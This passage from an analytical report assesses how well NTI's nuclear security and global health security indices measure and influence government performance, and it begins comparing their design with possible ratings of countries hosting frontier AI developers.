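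NTI's reasoning works well if the score measures how much confidence other countries can have in a government's security. Neighbours of a country with poorly guarded plutonium would share the consequences of a theft, so they can reasonably want more than a promise that it is secure. But the reasoning does not help a reader who wants to know how hard it would be to steal material from a particular site.

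### How other assessments compare

A second rating would be a useful check if it used different evidence. Hiroshima Prefecture's *Country-by-Country Evaluation*, part of the Hiroshima Report 2026, rates 27 countries on nuclear security, with separate ratings for disarmament and non-proliferation. Countries can earn up to 38 points for things like joining treaties, hosting reviews and reducing civilian use of highly enriched uranium, and lose up to 15 for the size of their stocks and for having power reactors or reprocessing plants.

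| Country | Points in 2026 | Percentage in 2026 | Percentage in 2025 | Points in 2026 without the deduction for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18 | 47.4% | 50.0% | 26 |
| Pakistan | 14 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 19 |
| United States | 14 | 36.8% | 60.5% | 27 |
| India | 9 | 23.7% | 26.3% | 17 |

India also ranks below Pakistan and China in Hiroshima Prefecture's ratings, with or without the deduction for exposure. This seems to support NTI's ranking, but the ratings are partly based on NTI's own 2023 scores, which Hiroshima Prefecture uses to judge how well countries apply the IAEA's security recommendations. Without that criterion and the deduction for exposure, India would have 16 points, Pakistan 17 and China 23. India's position below China therefore looks solid, but it is only one point below Pakistan.

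Many of the other criteria cover the same treaties, laws and voluntary commitments as NTI's questions. If a country has good laws that its sites ignore, both ratings are likely to be too generous.

The American result shows why agreement between ratings should be interpreted carefully. Both ratings show a large fall for the United States in 2026, but NTI attributes most of its fall to the loss of the NRC's independence, and the Hiroshima rating has no question about that. The United States, Russia and Israel each lost 3 points in the Hiroshima rating for attacking nuclear facilities, a deduction that doesn't reflect how well they protect their own. Scores also fell in 24 of the 27 countries, perhaps partly because of criteria that reward new activity in a particular year.

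Matthew Bunn's *Securing the Bomb* reports, from Harvard University's Managing the Atom project, judged where nuclear theft was most likely by considering the stockpile, its protection and the local threat together. The 2010 report singled out Pakistan, Russia and research reactors that use highly enriched uranium. Two years later, the first NTI Index ranked Russia 24th and Pakistan 31st out of 32 countries, so the two approaches broadly agreed about Russia and Pakistan.

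The NTI index and the Harvard series were not fully independent of each other. NTI funded the series and said the first index had benefited greatly from it. According to NTI's page *Matthew Bunn*, NTI also commissioned a report from him to grade efforts against nuclear terrorism.

An expert can draw on conversations with officials and knowledge of particular sites, which NTI's scoring rules would largely exclude. But readers have to trust the expert, and another expert might reach a different conclusion. A national score also cannot show how secure a particular site is, which matters for Bunn's concern about research reactors. These reactors are often on university campuses or at civilian laboratories, and one could be an easier target than a weapons store in a country with a much lower score.

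## Did NTI's health index predict how countries fared in the pandemic?

Nuclear terrorism has been too rare for anyone to check whether countries with high NTI Index scores suffer less of it. COVID-19 made such a check possible for NTI's Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the EIU published the first edition in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 emerged.

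The GHS Index works much like the nuclear one. For the first edition, researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, international norms, and the risk environment, which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in government. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and NTI and its partners warned that no country was fully prepared.

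### The first studies in 2020

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It ranked each country on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. The correlation between this ranking and the GHS ranking was −0.41, so countries with better scores tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third in the index, came last. But Australia and South Korea, which also had high scores, came second and third.

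Some of the study's data were poor. Its figures imply that 124 percent of New Zealand's patients had recovered, but fewer than 1 percent of Britain's. The poor data don't explain the result, though, because the study's ranking by deaths alone has a correlation of about −0.40 with the GHS ranking.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, looked at how quickly 26 countries detected a case imported from China. Air travel from Chinese cities with outbreaks explained most of the differences, and GHS scores added very little. They also looked at deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.31), but the score was not a significant predictor once the researchers allowed for other factors. The share of the population aged 65 or over was a significant predictor,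 and each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

The same study tested the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary World Health Organization (WHO) assessment that outside experts validate. It predicted deaths no better than the index did, so the index's reliance on public documents is unlikely to fully explain why it predicted deaths poorly.

Both studies ended within six months of the first reports from Wuhan, and later data gave a different result. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt 2022) compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom at several dates. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and deaths per head was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head, as the index's supporters would expect.

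### Why the choice of outcome changes the answer

Countries with low GHS scores tend to have weak surveillance. A country that rarely tests for a disease will report few deaths from it, so reported deaths make these countries look more successful than they were. They also tend to have younger populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Both differences make countries with high scores look worse by comparison.

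*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compared countries' GHS scores with their deaths per head 300 days after their first case, holding income constant. A score 10 percent higher was associated with about 3 percent more reported deaths. After correction for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths, and after correction for age as well, 10 percent fewer. Only the last result was near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

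The best-known defence of the index uses the same two corrections. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, studied 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier years would lead one to expect, so a country did not need to diagnose COVID-19 for a death to count. For each country they then calculated a mortality ratio:

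R = D ÷ Σ(u × p)

D is the number of excess deaths, p is the number of people in an age group, u is the American COVID-19 death rate for that group, and Σ is the sum over all age groups. A ratio above 1 means the country had more deaths than it would have had at American death rates.

Suppose the American rate were 1,000 deaths per 100,000 people aged 65 or over and 50 per 100,000 younger people. At those rates, a country with 20 percent of its people in the older group would have 240 expected deaths per 100,000, and one with 3 percent would have 78.5. If both had 160 excess deaths per 100,000, they would look equally successful before the correction for age. After it, their ratios of excess to expected deaths would be 0.67 and 2.04.

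Ledesma and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.11 between GHS scores and excess deaths per head before correcting for age. With the mortality ratio, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to do better. The link remained when they held income constant, but it depended on whose estimates of excess deaths they used. Their main source was the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

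| Source of excess deaths | Change in mortality ratio for 5 more GHS points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | +0.07 | −0.05 to +0.12 |
| The Economist | +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.08 |

The IHME estimates for countries scoring below 40 are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. The researchers suspect that the WHO and The Economist rely too much on reported deaths. This is plausible, since a post-mortem study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the country had reported. But the IHME also had to model deaths for almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, so the favourable result depends heavily on modelled deaths in the countries with the least data. Only the risk environment category predicted lower mortality with all three sets of estimates.

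The study was also not independent of the index. Three of its eight authors worked at NTI, and one of them had written the report for the index's 2021 edition with Jennifer Nuzzo, the study's senior author. This doesn't make the corrections wrong, and the researchers did publish their unfavorable results.

The study used United States death rates to correct for age and also kept the country in the sample. Using death rates from any of 21 other countries instead gave nearly identical ratios. The United States still did badly, ranking 41st of 57 high-income countries. NTI's *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality* calls the United States a key outlier and says 62 countries had lower ratios.

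### Newer studies on islands and income

*The Global Health Security Index*, a 2025 study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, analysed islands separately from other places. It compared the original 2019 scores with age-adjusted excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, controlling for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. On islands the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders.

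Geography may therefore have hidden some of the index's value in earlier studies. But Boyd and colleagues count the United Kingdom as an island, so the non-island group, where the index worked, excludes one of the countries that fit it worst.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Among 59 countries with complete monthly death records, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not in the following three years. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, most of the link disappeared. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, so the index may mainly have distinguished richer countries from poorer ones.

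Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real relationship harder to detect, and the sample included few poor countries. Even so, income is a serious problem for the index's defenders. Joseph Dieleman of IHME, which produced the estimates most favourable to the index, told Devex in *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong* that his team had "tortured the data looking for a relationship". In 2024 he and his colleagues argued in BMJ Global Health that tests of preparedness measures must account properly for national income.

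The results for individual questions suggest the same thing. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio. It accounts for 36 percent of the variation, compared with 15 percent for the total score, so a general rating of government would have predicted deaths better than a specialised index of 171 questions.

The index can also be tested against outcomes other than deaths. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, followed 191 countries over time. According to Boyd and colleagues, they found that higher scores helped prevent falls in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. This is evidence for the narrower claim that better-prepared countries kept routine health services going.

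### Having a capacity and using it

The index's creators have defended it by distinguishing a country's capacity from how well the country uses it. In April 2020, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* argued that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn’t fully leveraged". NTI also pointed to American weaknesses that the 2019 scores had already shown. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government.

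South Korea and Thailand illustrate this defence. They had capacities similar to America's but used them far better, according to the GHS Index website's summary of an article by the index's experts in the medical journal JAMA. American laboratories could have developed their own coronavirus tests, but federal restrictions stopped them until 29 February 2020.

The defence works less well for the American stockpile of protective equipment, which the government had not sufficiently replenished after the 2009 flu pandemic, according to the GHS Index website's own account of the US response. The country therefore lacked some of the capacity for which the index gave it credit. A better political response in 2020 could not have supplied the missing masks, although earlier spending could have.

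Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) says readers should not treat the index as a predictive measure, because political decisions, the type of disease and chance also affect outcomes. This is reasonable. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* argues that preparedness measures exist to identify gaps that governments should fill, and a list of gaps can be useful even if it predicts nothing. But NTI publicised the 2023 study as evidence that preparedness saved lives, and anyone who uses outcomes to support the index must also count them as evidence against it when they don't match its scores.

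According to *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, an international panel that reviewed the pandemic response called for a "fundamental reassessment" that would measure how countries operate under real stress, including where coordination and decisions might fail.

### What the 2021 edition changed

The 2021 edition had 171 questions, up from 140. It added contact tracing and included new or revised questions on misinformation and how governments communicate risk. It also gave partial credit to countries whose plans covered only one disease, often COVID-19.

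Economist Impact replaced the experts' weights with equal weights for the six categories because, it said, the health system and the risk environment had mattered a lot in the pandemic but had carried less weight than other categories in 2019. The new weights gave more influence to political conditions and public trust. On its own, though, the change would hardly have affected the leading countries' scores. With equal weights, the United States would have scored 83.1 instead of 83.5 in 2019, and the United Kingdom 77.2 instead of 77.9.

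The new edition still had no direct measure of whether leaders would use what their country had. Public confidence in government had been in the index from the start, but it was one of at least six questions within one of five risk indicators. If every question and indicator had equal weight within its group, the most a country could lose on public confidence would be:

100 ÷ (6 × 5 × 6) = 0.6 points

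Jessica Bell of NTI said in Devex's *2021 GHS Index finds world dangerously unprepared for future pandemics* that "deficiencies in any area can be crippling". An index that adds up scores can't reflect this, because high scores in some areas can offset a crippling weakness in another. The United States ranked first again in 2021, with 75.9 points, even though it still had the lowest possible score for public confidence.

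NTI and its partners have not published another global edition since. In 2026 they released the Africa Health Security Index, which NTI's *Tracking Health Security Progress and Building Resilience in Africa* presents as a way to help leaders direct resources.

### How far the evidence applies to theft and sabotage

The pandemic suggests that a high score for rules and resources does not reliably predict how an individual country will perform in a rare catastrophe. Even the studies most favourable to the GHS Index found only that higher-scoring countries tended to do better on average, and the top-ranked country was a prominent exception. The same limit would apply to any rating of AI host countries.

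This applies only partly to nuclear security. The COVID-19 pandemic lasted for years, and how countries fared depended on elected leaders and on whether millions of people followed advice. A theft or an act of sabotage may be over in minutes, and the outcome depends mainly on the guards, alarms and staff at one site. Public confidence in government would matter much less, and political leadership would matter mostly beforehand, through budgets and inspections.

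A national average may also be even less informative about theft than about disease, because thieves can choose the site with the weakest security. But mock attacks are far more realistic than any rehearsal of a two-year pandemic could be, so nuclear regulators have a better chance of finding weaknesses in advance.

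## Has the index changed what governments do?

NTI lists prompting better government policies among its goals, and it argues in its 2023 methodology that an index can push countries to improve, especially relative to one another. Some governments have used the index, and a few have probably acted on it. But most of the reforms that NTI credits to the index also had other causes.

### Fewer countries with nuclear material check their scores

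One sign that a government takes the index seriously is that it replies when NTI asks it to check its draft scores. NTI briefed 23 of the 25 material-holding countries while preparing the second edition, and 17 of them reviewed their data (NTI 2014). In 2016 NTI also invited countries that had nuclear facilities but no weapons-usable material, and 25 of 47 governments replied. The response rate has stayed just above half since then. NTI's *EIU Methodology* (2020) lists replies from 27 of the 49 countries and areas invited, and 26 of 49 replied for the 2023 edition.

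These totals hide a decline among the countries with material. The table's third column counts only the 22 countries that were in the materials ranking in all three editions, so countries leaving the ranking don't affect it.

| Edition | Replies from all those invited | Replies from the same 22 material-holding countries | Nuclear-armed countries that replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 of 25 | 15 | France, United Kingdom, United States |
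| 2020 | 27 of 49 | 13 | China, France, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2023 | 26 of 49 | 10 | United Kingdom |

China, France, Poland and the United States replied in 2020 but not in 2023, while Bulgaria, Jordan and Spain did the opposite. The total fell by only one, but NTI lost three of the four nuclear-armed countries that had taken part. India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia did not reply in any of the three editions. Before the 2018 edition, Erin Dumbacher of NTI wrote that more than half of the governments with weapons-usable material had taken part in earlier rounds, but this was no longer true by 2023.

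A missing reply is hard to interpret. The United States replied in the round that ended in March 2020, under Donald Trump, but not three years later under Joe Biden, so its silence was not simply a result of hostility to international cooperation. Officials may have been busy or thought the draft scores were right.

Replies also do not show that the index has influenced governments, since a government may reply only to protect its score. Countries can also improve without replying. NTI named Pakistan the most improved nuclear-armed country in 2014 and the most improved material-holding country in 2020, but Pakistan did not reply in either year.

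### Governments that used the index and governments that ignored it

Governments with high scores have the most reason to talk about them. Finland, which led the sabotage ranking in 2016, cited its scores in a progress report to that year's Nuclear Security Summit and called for "continuous improvement" of its security regime. Dumbacher said the index had clearly helped Finland and Australia to clarify their priorities. But both were already doing well, and a government can advertise a good score without changing any policy.

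Some governments have helped NTI promote the index. *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing* (2014) cites Mexico's ambassador, who appeared in a video at the launch of the second edition and called the removal of nuclear material a win for everyone. The speakers NTI announced for its 2026 launch included the head of Senegal's nuclear regulator and the chairman of Jordan's Atomic Energy Commission. Such officials may find international recognition useful when they ask their finance ministries for money and staff.

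India has ranked low since the first edition. The Indian objections covered so far came from outside the government. Sastry and Nayan worked at a research institute that the defence ministry funds, and Prabhu was a commentator. Prabhu still thought a simple index was worth having, because a report that allowed for every country's peculiarities would interest only experts. That wider interest in a simple index is also the main reason to expect a ranking to put pressure on governments. But a simple ranking is easy to dispute, and in India the debate was partly about whether NTI had ranked the country fairly.

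Many governments at the bottom of the support ranking seem to have ignored the index at first. In the 2014 results, 20 of the 37 lowest-scoring countries had the same overall score as in 2012. Fourteen had gained points, usually between one and three, and three had lost points. Scores changed even less in Global Norms, the category that a government can improve by joining treaties. Only three of the 37 lowest-scoring countries in that category had gained points.

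These figures understate the response somewhat, because a country that improved a lot would have left the bottom group. Two years is also a short time to ratify a treaty. NTI counted 22 countries with little or no material that had joined key agreements since September 2011, and 18 that had made new voluntary commitments. Still, if low ranks embarrassed governments into acting, the lowest-ranked countries should have improved more.

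### Did the index cause reforms in Japan, Canada and the United States?

NTI's most specific claims of influence are about Japan and Canada. NTI reported that after the first edition, Japan carried out reforms "taking into account the NTI Index" and asked NTI how it could do better. It also reported that Canada sped up its ratification of the 2005 Amendment and of a separate convention on nuclear terrorism.

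Japan is the stronger case, because its officials approached NTI themselves. But its most important reform, a new independent regulator, was a response to the Fukushima disaster. The cabinet decided to create it in August 2011, five months before the first index came out. Rohlfing acknowledged the disaster's role at the 2014 launch, when she urged other countries not to wait for a similar one before strengthening their regulators. The index may have had more effect on Japan's rules about insiders, which have less to do with Fukushima.

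Canada's government introduced the bill it needed for ratification on 27 March 2012, more than two months after the first index and on the second day of the Seoul summit. NTI may have made the bill a higher priority, but prime ministers also like to have something to announce at summits. The date alone doesn't show how much either influenced the government.

NTI criticized the United States openly. At the 2014 launch, Rohlfing said she had to "call out" the country because Congress had not passed the legislation needed to complete ratification of the same two treaties, despite a 2010 government promise. Congress passed the legislation in June 2015 as part of a surveillance law, and the United States ratified both treaties that year.

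NTI's criticism may have helped to keep attention on the issue, but it is unlikely to have changed the outcome. The Senate had approved the treaties in 2008, and the House of Representatives had passed a version of the legislation in 2013. NTI was one of several groups pressing for a step that the president already supported.

On its current website, NTI attributes the progress of this period to the summits and describes the years since as a time of significant backsliding. In 2014 it traced 12 score improvements in eight countries directly to summit pledges. NTI also claims that the index helped shape the summits' agenda, which would give the index an indirect share of the credit. Officials did hear about the index when NTI presented it to a nuclear security symposium held alongside the Seoul summit. But the first summit had already taken place in 2010, so the index can't be why leaders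 took up the subject.

### Why ten countries gave up their material

NTI says the index continues to spur countries to reduce their stocks of highly enriched uranium (HEU). Since the first edition, ten countries have removed enough material to leave the materials ranking. These removals are useful for testing NTI's influence because they have clear dates, and two of them show how long the process takes.

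**Ukraine.** At the first summit, in April 2010, President Viktor Yanukovych promised to give up all of Ukraine's HEU by the next summit. The United States offered to pay for the work and help build a new research facility. Shipments to Russia began that year. The first index appeared in January 2012, and the last of the HEU left in March, just before the Seoul summit. By the time NTI published a score for Ukraine, the government had made its decision and most of the work was done.

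The index probably had little to do with Hungary's removal of its HEU. In 2008 an American programme helped ship more than 150 kilograms of it, in spent fuel, to Russia. The last shipment left in November 2013, nearly two years after the first index. Although that left time for some influence, the removal completed a plan that was already under way when NTI was still designing its questions. Hungary also had little reason to be embarrassed by the index, because it had come second in the world, as Security Magazine reported.

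The index had more time to influence Uzbekistan, Argentina and Poland, which left the ranking after the 2014 edition, but American removal programmes also operated in those countries. Looking at removals over a longer period helps separate the effects of the summits and the index, because they began and ended at different times. The figures up to 2011 come from a historical chart in NTI's 2014 report, and the later ones from changes in the materials ranking.

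| Period | Summits under way? | Index published? | Countries and areas that removed all or most of their material | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2009 | No | No | 17 | 0.9 |
| 2010 and 2011 | Yes | No | 3 | 1.5 |
| January 2012 to September 2018 | Until 2016 | Yes | 10 | 1.5 |
| September 2018 to September 2026 | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Removals were no more frequent after NTI began publishing the index than in the two years before. The fastest four-year period before the first edition was 2007 to 2010, when ten countries and areas removed all their stocks. After the summits ended, NTI kept publishing scores, but removals largely stopped. This suggests that American money and summit deadlines mattered much more than the index.

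The record of removing weapons-usable nuclear material isn't conclusive evidence of whether the index changed what governments do. The easiest removals came first. Most of the material went to Russia or the United States, and cooperation with Russia has become much harder. The index might have kept removals going for a few years when they would otherwise have slowed.

Italy's record weakens the case that either the index or the summits led countries to remove their weapons-usable material. Italy had promised to remove all of its material by the March 2014 summit, and its government reviewed its draft index scores in 2014, 2020 and 2023. Yet in 2023 NTI still listed Italy among the countries with at least 1 kilogram. Cooperating with the index and making a summit pledge do not guarantee that a country will remove its material.

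### What would show that the index had an effect of its own?

Scores alone can't show whether the index has changed what governments do. If a government improves its rules after a summit, a terrorist attack or an IAEA mission, its score rises whether or not anyone in the government has read the index. A good test needs some estimate of what governments would have done without the index.

One option is to compare a rule that NTI scores with a similar rule that it doesn't. Let A be the share of countries that have the scored rule and B the share that have the unscored one, each measured before (0) and after (1) NTI adds the first rule to the index. The estimated effect E is:

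E = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Suppose the scored rule spread from 40 to 60 percent of countries, and the unscored rule from 35 to 50 percent. Most of the scored rule's rise probably had a cause common to both rules. The estimated effect of the index is (60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 5 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the two rules would have spread at the same rate without the index, which researchers can check by looking at earlier years.

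The launch of the sabotage ranking in 2016 makes it possible to test whether being rated changes what governments do. Before then, NTI rated site security in Japan but not in South Korea. If being rated matters, countries such as South Korea should have begun tightening their rules faster after 2016, relative to countries that NTI had rated since 2012. Because laws are dated, a researcher could work out what rules the newly rated countries had in earlier years.

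Rules on joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces allow a rougher test of the index's influence. In its 2020 methodology, NTI marked its question on coordinating the response to an attack as new or revised. According to NTI, requirements for joint exercises had already been spreading since the late 2010s, and their spread has since stalled. That doesn't look much like governments responding to the question, but this is only one rule, and governments can take years to write regulations.

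A cabinet paper, a regulator's budget request or a record of a parliamentary debate would be better evidence still if it showed that officials changed a rule because of the score. Japan's contacts with NTI suggest that such documents may exist. NTI could also ask governments during data confirmation what prompted each new rule, although they might be tempted to flatter NTI.

### What research on other rankings has found

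Political scientists have tested other ratings more thoroughly. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers and puts some on a watch list. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and even more likely if they were on the watch list.

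In a 2019 article, *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons described three ways a rating can put pressure on a government. It can give voters, journalists and opposition parties a reason to complain. It can work directly on ministers and officials, who care about their standing among their peers. Or it can influence outsiders with something to offer, such as investors and aid donors.

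In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons examined the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which rated countries on how easily a firm could complete tasks such as registering, getting a building permit and enforcing a contract. Using press coverage and data on countries' regulations, they found that governments changed their rules in response to the public ranking, and that some reorganised parts of the civil service to improve their position. In an experiment they ran, the ranking also influenced how American portfolio managers viewed countries as places to invest.

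Their main case study was India. Narendra Modi's government set a target of reaching the top 50, made different ministries responsible for different parts of the score, and ranked India's states against one another. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

India worked hard to climb the Doing Business ranking but did not reply to the compilers of the NTI index. Nuclear secrecy explains part of the difference, and so do the rewards. Modi could expect a better Doing Business rank to bring foreign investment, and he could campaign on it. Indian voters would have noticed very little benefit from a better NTI rank.

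The Aid Transparency Index is a closer comparison than a World Bank ranking, which has advantages that NTI lacks. A small British charity, Publish What You Fund, uses the index to rate how openly donors report their spending. In *A Race to the Top?* (2019), Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver compared donors' openness before and after the charity began rating them and drew on more than 150 interviews. They found that the index changed what donors published, mainly by spreading professional norms and creating peer pressure among officials. A small organisation with no money to hand out can therefore have influence if the right officials pay attention.

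Doing Business also shows that data can be altered when a ranking matters too much. The World Bank ended it in September 2021 after finding that staff had changed data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, changes to China's data kept it at 78th place in the 2018 edition, when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. The Bank was seeking support for a capital increase at the time, and China was one of its larger shareholders. Kristalina Georgieva, a senior Bank official who had gone on to lead the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing.

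NTI is less exposed to this kind of pressure, because the governments it rates do not own it. The second edition's donors included the investors Warren Buffett and George Russell as well as American foundations. But NTI depends on governments for information and access. The British energy department co-hosted the launch of the 2026 edition, in which NTI rated the United Kingdom. NTI should be especially careful to publish its reasons when it raises a partner's score.

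Governments can also improve a rank without improving much else. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the official times in Doing Business with what firms reported in surveys, and found that the official times were a poor guide to how long firms waited. NTI mostly scores written rules, so even good evidence that governments had changed their laws to gain points would not prove that sites were better protected.

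### Who would press a government to improve its nuclear security?

Voters are usually unlikely to press governments to respond to the index. People rarely see how well a nuclear site is guarded, and an attack that guards prevent may never make the news. This could change as companies plan reactors closer to cities. NTI suggests that joint exercises can build trust with local residents, who would have a direct interest in knowing whether their plant had held any. However, the index's scores are national, and residents want information about their own site.

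Investors have little influence over the countries with the largest stocks of nuclear material. Russia and the United States do not need a foreign lender's approval to store plutonium. Countries planning their first reactors, however, need suppliers and often foreign finance. NTI features Ghana as a country building its nuclear security system before its first reactor. A good score could help such a government reassure suppliers, but they can also ask for detailed plans and probably trust those more.

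NTI also has no rewards or penalties of its own. By contrast, the United States can withhold some kinds of aid from countries in the lowest tier of its human trafficking report. The closest equivalent in nuclear security is the money and equipment that governments and the IAEA provide for their own reasons, and they don't have to consult the NTI Index first.

Officials and experts are probably the index's most important audience. Regulators meet at the IAEA and know their counterparts, and some advise NTI. The 2026 expert panel included a nuclear security officer who works for Nigeria's national security adviser. The index gives such people a list of rules their countries lack and examples of countries that have them. On launch day, the Carnegie Endowment included the new edition in its nuclear policy newsletter, which reaches these specialists much more reliably than it reaches voters.

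The summits made this channel much stronger because the officials' bosses also had to attend and face their peers. NTI seems to have known that publishing the index alone would not be enough once the summits ended. In 2019 it held a competition, the NTI Nuclear Security Index Challenge, for proposals on how to use the rankings to spur government action.

Contact with NTI is unlikely to explain the recent gains among Global South countries outside the materials ranking, because NTI does not offer most of them the chance to confirm its data. If the index influenced these countries, it must have done so through publicity or experts. Help from the IAEA and other governments is at least as likely an explanation.

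### What the declines of 2023 and 2026 say about its influence

Many of the most powerful governments have recently made decisions that lowered their scores. NTI found that eight countries had enlarged their stocks before the 2023 edition, and seven of them have nuclear weapons. In the 2026 edition, the scores of the United States and Russia both fell sharply.

The index was never likely to stop these decisions. Under the 2023 weights, the question of whether a country's stock was growing accounted for about 25 percent of Quantities and Sites, which in turn supplied 19 percent of the total. The most a government could lose by producing more material was therefore:

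100 × 0.25 × 0.19 = 4.75 points

No government that believes it needs more warheads will give them up for less than 5 points. The American case is more telling, because an independent regulator was worth twice as much and the government could have kept it with little sacrifice. The Trump administration weakened that independence anyway because it wanted faster reactor licensing, and a lower score from a nonprofit was not a serious deterrent.

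These declines are strong evidence that the index can't restrain a major power that has decided on a different policy. They are weaker evidence that it can't influence smaller decisions, such as whether to require staff to report suspicious behaviour. On those, no minister has a strong view, and an official with a good argument might win. The declines might have been worse without the index, though nobody has shown this.

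NTI can reply that a rating is useful even if the government it criticises ignores it. NTI's 2014 report quoted the journalist David Hoffman, who thought the index could serve as "a public early warning system". A fixed set of questions makes it harder for a government to describe a decline as a reform, and comparing countries shows whether other countries are moving in the same direction.

The warning can come late, however. The last two editions each appeared about three years after the previous one, and NTI published its 2026 scores 19 months after Trump's first order on independent agencies. An annual update of a few important questions, such as the regulator's independence, would have been a much more useful warning.

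The score is still useful as a record. NTI rated the United States with the same questions before and after the orders, so members of Congress who want to restore the NRC's independence can point to both ratings. They could not make that comparison if NTI had started rating the country only after the orders.

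## Which parts of the design suit countries that host frontier AI developers?

A frontier AI developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models, and an AI host country is a country whose laws such a developer operates under. A rating of AI host countries could copy most of NTI's method of asking questions, but much less of its treatment of quantities of material. This is because an AI model is a set of files, which a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place.

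### Proposals that borrow from nuclear governance

People who want to govern AI like nuclear technology usually have the IAEA in mind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls its safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, AI counterparts to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies.

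Other proposals draw on the regulation of nuclear operators. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI with civilian nuclear power as a "security-critical" sector and proposes a legally required system for handling AI incidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It notes that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures.

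Both proposals suggest questions for a country rating, such as whether developers have a legal duty to report incidents and whether they are liable for what a thief does with a stolen model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### Existing ratings of how countries govern AI

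The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) may have the design closest to NTI's. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its researchers used public sources to answer yes-or-no questions about 24 countries, grouped the questions into 22 indicators, and placed each country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D) on each indicator.

| Rating | Countries | Form of the results |
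|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 24 | A tier for each of 22 indicators, with no totals or ranks |
| Global Index for AI Safety | 40 | Ranks based on six pillars, one of which is existential safety |
| AI Regulation Map | 196 | Scores on five dimensions and a composite, updated monthly |

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) and the *AI Regulation Map* are more conventional composite indices. *Creating a TAI Governance Standard* proposes a looser standard, modelled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, with three goals and nine subgoals for "transformative" AI. It assumes, as NTI does, that poor results will push governments to act.

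The World Internet Conference's tiers improve on NTI's arithmetic in one important way. To reach tier S for laws and policies, a country must meet six conditions. Five of them concern rules, strategies and ethical principles, and the sixth is that a regulator has issued a penalty, ban or other decision about a specific AI product. Suppose a country meets the first five, but its regulators have never investigated or acted on any AI product. If each condition were worth one point, as in many of NTI's indicators, the country would score:

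100 × (5 ÷ 6) = 83

Under the conference's rules it gets only a B, because tier A also requires some regulatory action. A government therefore can't make up for a lack of enforcement by writing more rules.

The conference says its results are not a ranking of countries. That probably made cooperation easier, since its contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and other AI companies, as well as academics in China and Europe. But it also gives up the pressure that a published ranking creates. None of the assessment's 22 indicators specifically covers protecting AI models from theft, the closest parallel to the subject of NTI's materials ranking.

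The feature-by-feature comparison that follows is original reasoning from the nuclear record, not a summary of a published proposal.

### Which countries would be ranked?

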